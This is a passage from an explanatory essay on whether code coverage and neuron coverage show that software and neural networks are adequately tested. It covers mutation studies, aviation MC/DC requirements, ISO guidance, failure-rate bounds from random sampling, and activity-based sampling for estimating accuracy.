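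To measure how well a suite finds faults, they made small changes to each program, such as negating a condition or removing a call, and counted how many of these altered versions, called mutants, the suite detected. They scored each suite on the share of all mutants it detected and on the share it detected in the code it ran, because a suite can run more code without testing that code more thoroughly. Suppose suite A runs 50% of the code and detects 80% of the mutants there, while suite B runs 60% and detects 70%. If mutants are equally common everywhere, B detects more of them overall, 42% compared with A's 40%, even though A tests the code it runs more thoroughly.

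The table gives the Kendall's tau correlation between statement coverage and each score when suites of all sizes are pooled.

| Program | Share of all mutants detected | Share detected in the code the suite runs |
|---|---|---|
| Apache POI | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| Closure | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| HSQLDB | 0.81 | −0.35 |
| JFreeChart | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| Joda Time | 0.85 | 0.80 |

When Inozemtseva and Holmes compared only suites of the same size, every correlation fell. For Joda Time, correlations of 0.80 to 0.85 dropped to about zero. For Apache POI, the correlation when all mutants were counted dropped from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85, which is still useful. In general, correlations were moderate when all mutants were counted and low when only mutants in the code a suite runs were counted. Stricter coverage criteria did no better, because they ranked the suites in almost the same order as statement coverage.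 They conclude that low coverage may indicate that a suite is inadequate, but high coverage does not indicate that it is effective.

A weakness of the study is that it treats any mutant that a program's full test suite missed as impossible to detect, which removes up to 35% of the mutants. The HSQLDB figures are also odd, because the full suite runs only 27% of that program's statements but detected 99.6% of the mutants. A test cannot detect a change in code it never runs, so either the mutation tool put nearly all its changes in code that the tests run or the count is wrong.

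#### The replies

*Code coverage for suite evaluation by developers* (2014), by Gopinath and colleagues, appeared at the same conference and reported a result more favourable to coverage. It evaluates the existing suites of many open-source projects, because developers usually need to judge one suite rather than compare several. Across projects, statement coverage was the best predictor of how many mutants a suite detected. This supports using coverage to spot a poorly tested project, but not to choose between two equally large suites for the same project.

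Gopinath and Holmes later joined Chen and other colleagues in arguing, in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria* (2020), that fixing the size of random suites is misleading. (This is a different Chen from the one who compared equal-sized suites for neural networks.) Developers write tests to exercise features or reproduce bugs, not to reach a certain number, so random suites don't resemble theirs. Size and coverage are also so closely tied that holding one fixed removes much of the variation in the other.

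Their statistical objection concerns studies that record only whether a suite found one particular fault. If a share $p$ of the suites find it, and coverage follows a bell curve, the correlation cannot exceed

$$r_{max} = \frac{e^{-z^2/2}}{\sqrt{2\pi p(1-p)}},$$

where $z$ is the point on a standard bell curve with a share $p$ of the curve above it. The limit is 0.80 when half the suites find the fault and 0.58 when 90% do. In one case, 23 of 6,068 tests could detect the fault. Random suites containing a tenth of the tests found it 91% of the time, so even a perfect relationship would have looked moderate. This objection does not apply directly to Inozemtseva and Holmes, who measured the share of thousands of mutants that a suite detected.

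Chen and colleagues then compared suites in a way closer to how developers might use coverage. For each of 231 real faults in Java programs, they built 100 suites by drawing existing tests at random and keeping each one that added coverage, until no test could add more. These suites found the fault more often than random suites of the same size, and did at least as well as suites chosen to detect mutants. Once coverage was full, however, targeting mutants found more faults than starting another round of coverage. Shrinking a suite while keeping full coverage also often removed the test that found the fault. So in ordinary software, coverage is useful for choosing which test to add next, but full coverage is weak evidence that testing can stop.

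Harel-Canada and colleagues compare their result for neural networks with Inozemtseva and Holmes's result for code coverage, but the evidence for neuron coverage is weaker. In equal-sized suites of natural inputs, neuron coverage hardly correlated with failures. The objection to fixing suite size also applies less here, because each test of a classifier is a single input that needs a single label, so the number of inputs is a fair measure of effort. The closest counterpart to the experiment with 231 faults had the opposite result. When Feng and colleagues ordered digits by added neuron coverage at a threshold of 0.75, the order did worse than chance.

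### Why aviation standards still require structural coverage

The aviation standard DO-178B requires MC/DC, the criterion in which each condition must independently affect a decision. Inozemtseva and Holmes suggest that this requirement may increase costs without necessarily improving quality, but the standard does not treat coverage as proof that tests are good. According to Hayhurst and Veerhusen's *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, engineers first write tests from the requirements, which state what the software should do, and then measure how much of the code those tests reach. An official clarification of the standard gives this measurement three purposes: to provide evidence that engineers checked the code structure to the required degree, help show that the software has no unintended functions, and establish how thorough the tests are.

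Chilenski and Kurtz (2007), in *Object-Oriented Technology Verification Phase 3 Report*, explain why aviation engineers need to check both requirements coverage and structural coverage. Checking that every requirement has a test will generally reveal a function that nobody implemented, but not code that nobody asked for. Structural coverage will generally reveal the extra code, but not the missing function. Suppose a leap-year function lacks the rule for century years and contains a forgotten branch that returns "true" for 9999. A test written from the century rule exposes the omission. The tests will probably never run the forgotten branch, because no requirement mentions 9999, but the coverage report will list it as not executed.

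The engineers then have to explain the gap. They may have overlooked a test or a requirement, or the program may contain unnecessary code. The 100% target is useful largely because it requires such an explanation for every unexecuted part.

Hayhurst and Veerhusen cite a 1999 industry survey in which 74% of respondents called the cost of MC/DC substantial or nearly prohibitive. They also cite a case study by Dupuy and Leveson, in which the extra tests needed for MC/DC found important errors, and reaching MC/DC cost little more than reaching weaker levels of coverage.

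The requirement remains in the standard's current version. LDRA's *DO-178C & Structural Coverage Analysis* (2025), from a company that sells testing tools, describes targets of 100% for statement coverage, decision coverage or MC/DC, depending on how critical the software is. NASA's software handbook calls for 100% MC/DC in safety-critical software and lists similar standards for cars and nuclear plants.

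Neuron coverage lacks the other half of this arrangement. No requirement corresponds to a particular neuron, so engineers can rarely account for a gap.

Full neuron coverage does not rule out unintended functions either. Usman and colleagues' digit classifier with the white-square backdoor reached 100% neuron coverage, at a threshold of 0, on a suite of 1,000 ordinary digits without the square. It classified 98.5% of those digits correctly, and 10.4% of images with the square. In ordinary software, a coverage report would have shown a hidden branch as unexecuted code, but here the hidden behaviour uses neurons that ordinary digits also activate.

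### Neuron coverage in standards for machine learning

International guidance on testing AI, published by the standards bodies ISO/IEC as technical report TR 29119-11 (2020), lists neuron coverage first among its measures for neural networks, followed by threshold, sign-change, value-change, sign-sign and layer coverage. A separate clause covers how effective these measures are. A developer can cite the report to show that neuron coverage is a recognised measure. However, ISO publishes technical reports as information rather than requirements, so the report's definition of neuron coverage doesn't set a level that a network must reach to pass.

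A newer specification, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI* (2025), takes a risk-based approach, in which testers identify a system's risks and choose methods to address them. Its final draft has a section on specialist coverage measures, along with sections on testing data quality and AI models. Under this approach, a tester who reports neuron coverage should be able to say which risk it addresses. The evidence gives little reason to choose neuron coverage when the risk is wrong answers on natural inputs.

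Aviation regulators are still writing their rules for AI. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that they cover two levels of AI, one that assists people and one that works together with them, and that EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 applying the general framework to particular areas of aviation. EASA had already published a concept paper with guidance for machine learning at the same two levels.

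### What a claim of sufficient testing needs

Anyone who claims that testing can stop has to say what the network is for. Li and colleagues argue that testing a network without considering where it will operate is meaningless, because no learning method is better than every other in all possible settings. They distinguish debug testing, which looks for inputs that cause errors, from operational testing, which estimates how often a system will fail in a particular setting. Coverage-guided tools do debug testing. They may find many failures, but they select or alter the inputs they test, so the share of those inputs that fail is not the failure rate in use.

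To estimate that rate, a tester needs a stated domain of use, a valid oracle, and a random sample of inputs from that domain. Suppose 3,000 independent inputs produce no failures. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of this is $(1-p)^{3000}$. Setting the chance at 5% gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/3000} \approx 0.000998,$$

or just under 0.1%. If the network failed on 0.1% of inputs or more, a run of 3,000 correct answers would happen less than 5% of the time. The tester can therefore put the failure rate below about 0.1% with 95% confidence. A quick approximation is 3 divided by the number of inputs, so a limit of one failure in 10,000 takes about 30,000 inputs without a failure, and one in a million takes about three million.

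This calculation does not use neuron coverage, so the bound is the same whether the 3,000 inputs activated 40% of the neurons or all of them. Nine images of digits, brightened until they reach full coverage, give no bound because they are not a sample of the inputs the network will receive.

Whether 0.1% is low enough depends on the use. A network that handles a million inputs a day could fail 1,000 times a day without exceeding that rate. A single failure among the 3,000 sampled inputs raises the bound to about 0.16%. If the developers retrain the network to correct that failure, they need a fresh sample. The bound applies only to the network they tested, and the old inputs have influenced the new one.

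The limit also depends on the other conditions. If the oracle catches only half of all failures, the limit after 3,000 apparent successes is 0.2%, not 0.1%. Similar inputs also provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones. At 30 frames a second, 3,000 consecutive frames from a car's camera cover 100 seconds of driving, perhaps on one road in one kind of weather.

#### Changed conditions and deliberate attack

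The bound holds only while the mix of inputs stays the same. For example, a driving network might fail on 9% of foggy images and never on others. If 1% of images are foggy, the overall failure rate is 0.09%, and a random sample of 3,000 has about a 7% chance of containing no failures. In a region where half the images are foggy, the same network would fail on 4.5% of images. About 30 of the original 3,000 images would be foggy, and 30 correct answers would only put an upper bound of 9.5% on the failure rate in fog, so a tester who expects fog should sample foggy images separately.

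Internal activity may help detect such a change. If data from the new region activates neurons that neither the tests nor the old data activated, the tester has a reason to collect and label a new sample. But finding no newly active neurons is not evidence that the old bound still holds, since fog could change which neurons are active together without activating new ones.

An attacker doesn't draw inputs at random, so a low failure rate in ordinary use doesn't show that a network will withstand a deliberate search for failures. Usman and colleagues' backdoored classifier was 98.6% accurate on the full set of ordinary test images, despite its failures on images with the trigger. Another of their digit classifiers was 97.9% accurate on ordinary images but 28.4% accurate on images altered by a one-step attack. Anyone claiming that a network resists attacks has to test for that separately and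 state which changes an attacker can make.

### Using neuron activity to choose a smaller sample

Operational testing needs fewer labels if the tester uses Li and colleagues' method of choosing a representative sample by activity in the last hidden layer. It works as follows:

1. Divide each neuron's output range into 20 equal sections, and record the share of the full collection that falls in each one.
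2. Pick 30 inputs at random to start the sample.
3. Draw 300 random groups of five more inputs, and add the group that brings the sample's shares closest to those of the full collection.
4. Repeat step 3 until the sample is as large as the labelling budget allows.
5. Label the sample and calculate the network's accuracy on it.

The measure of closeness in step 3 is the average cross-entropy,

$$-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{z=1}^{20} P_S^{i}(z)\,\log P_T^{i}(z),$$

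where $m$ is the number of neurons, $P_S^{i}(z)$ is the share of the full collection for which neuron $i$'s output falls in section $z$, and $P_T^{i}(z)$ is the same share for the sample. It is lowest when the two sets of shares match.

Li and colleagues show that if every section were equally common in use, the best sample would spread evenly over the sections, which is also how a suite scores well on a coverage criterion. Real data is rarely so even. Suppose a neuron has four sections, containing 70%, 20%, 9% and 1% of operational inputs, and the network's accuracy in them is 99%, 95%, 80% and 40%. Its accuracy in use is 95.9%, but a suite with equal numbers from each section would give 78.5%. That suite is better for finding failures, but it badly understates the network's accuracy in use.

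In 16 experiments with digits, driving scenes and ImageNet photographs, the variance of Li and colleagues' estimate was 38% to 71% of the variance from simple random sampling. Variance is inversely proportional to sample size, so at 50% their method needs half as many labels for the same precision. When they swapped two digits' labels in the training data, which left the networks only 77% to 80% accurate, their method still had 38% to 50% of the variance of random sampling, while grouping images by the network's confidence had roughly three to four times the variance of random sampling. Choosing 100 images took eight seconds for LeNet-5 and seven minutes for the much larger VGG-19.

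The saving was smallest, at about 30%, for the most accurate network, a LeNet-5 that classified 98.7% of digits correctly. Safety claims usually concern failure rates far below this network's 1.3%. Li and colleagues also call their estimate unbiased, but this depends on the sample matching the full collection's combinations of neuron outputs, and their algorithm matches each neuron's outputs separately.

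A tester also cannot combine this method with the bound from 3,000 inputs, because that calculation requires independent random draws and step 3 chooses each group according to what is already in the sample. Choosing inputs by the neuron activity they produce can reduce the work needed to estimate accuracy, but the 0.1% limit still requires 3,000 randomly drawn inputs with reliable labels.
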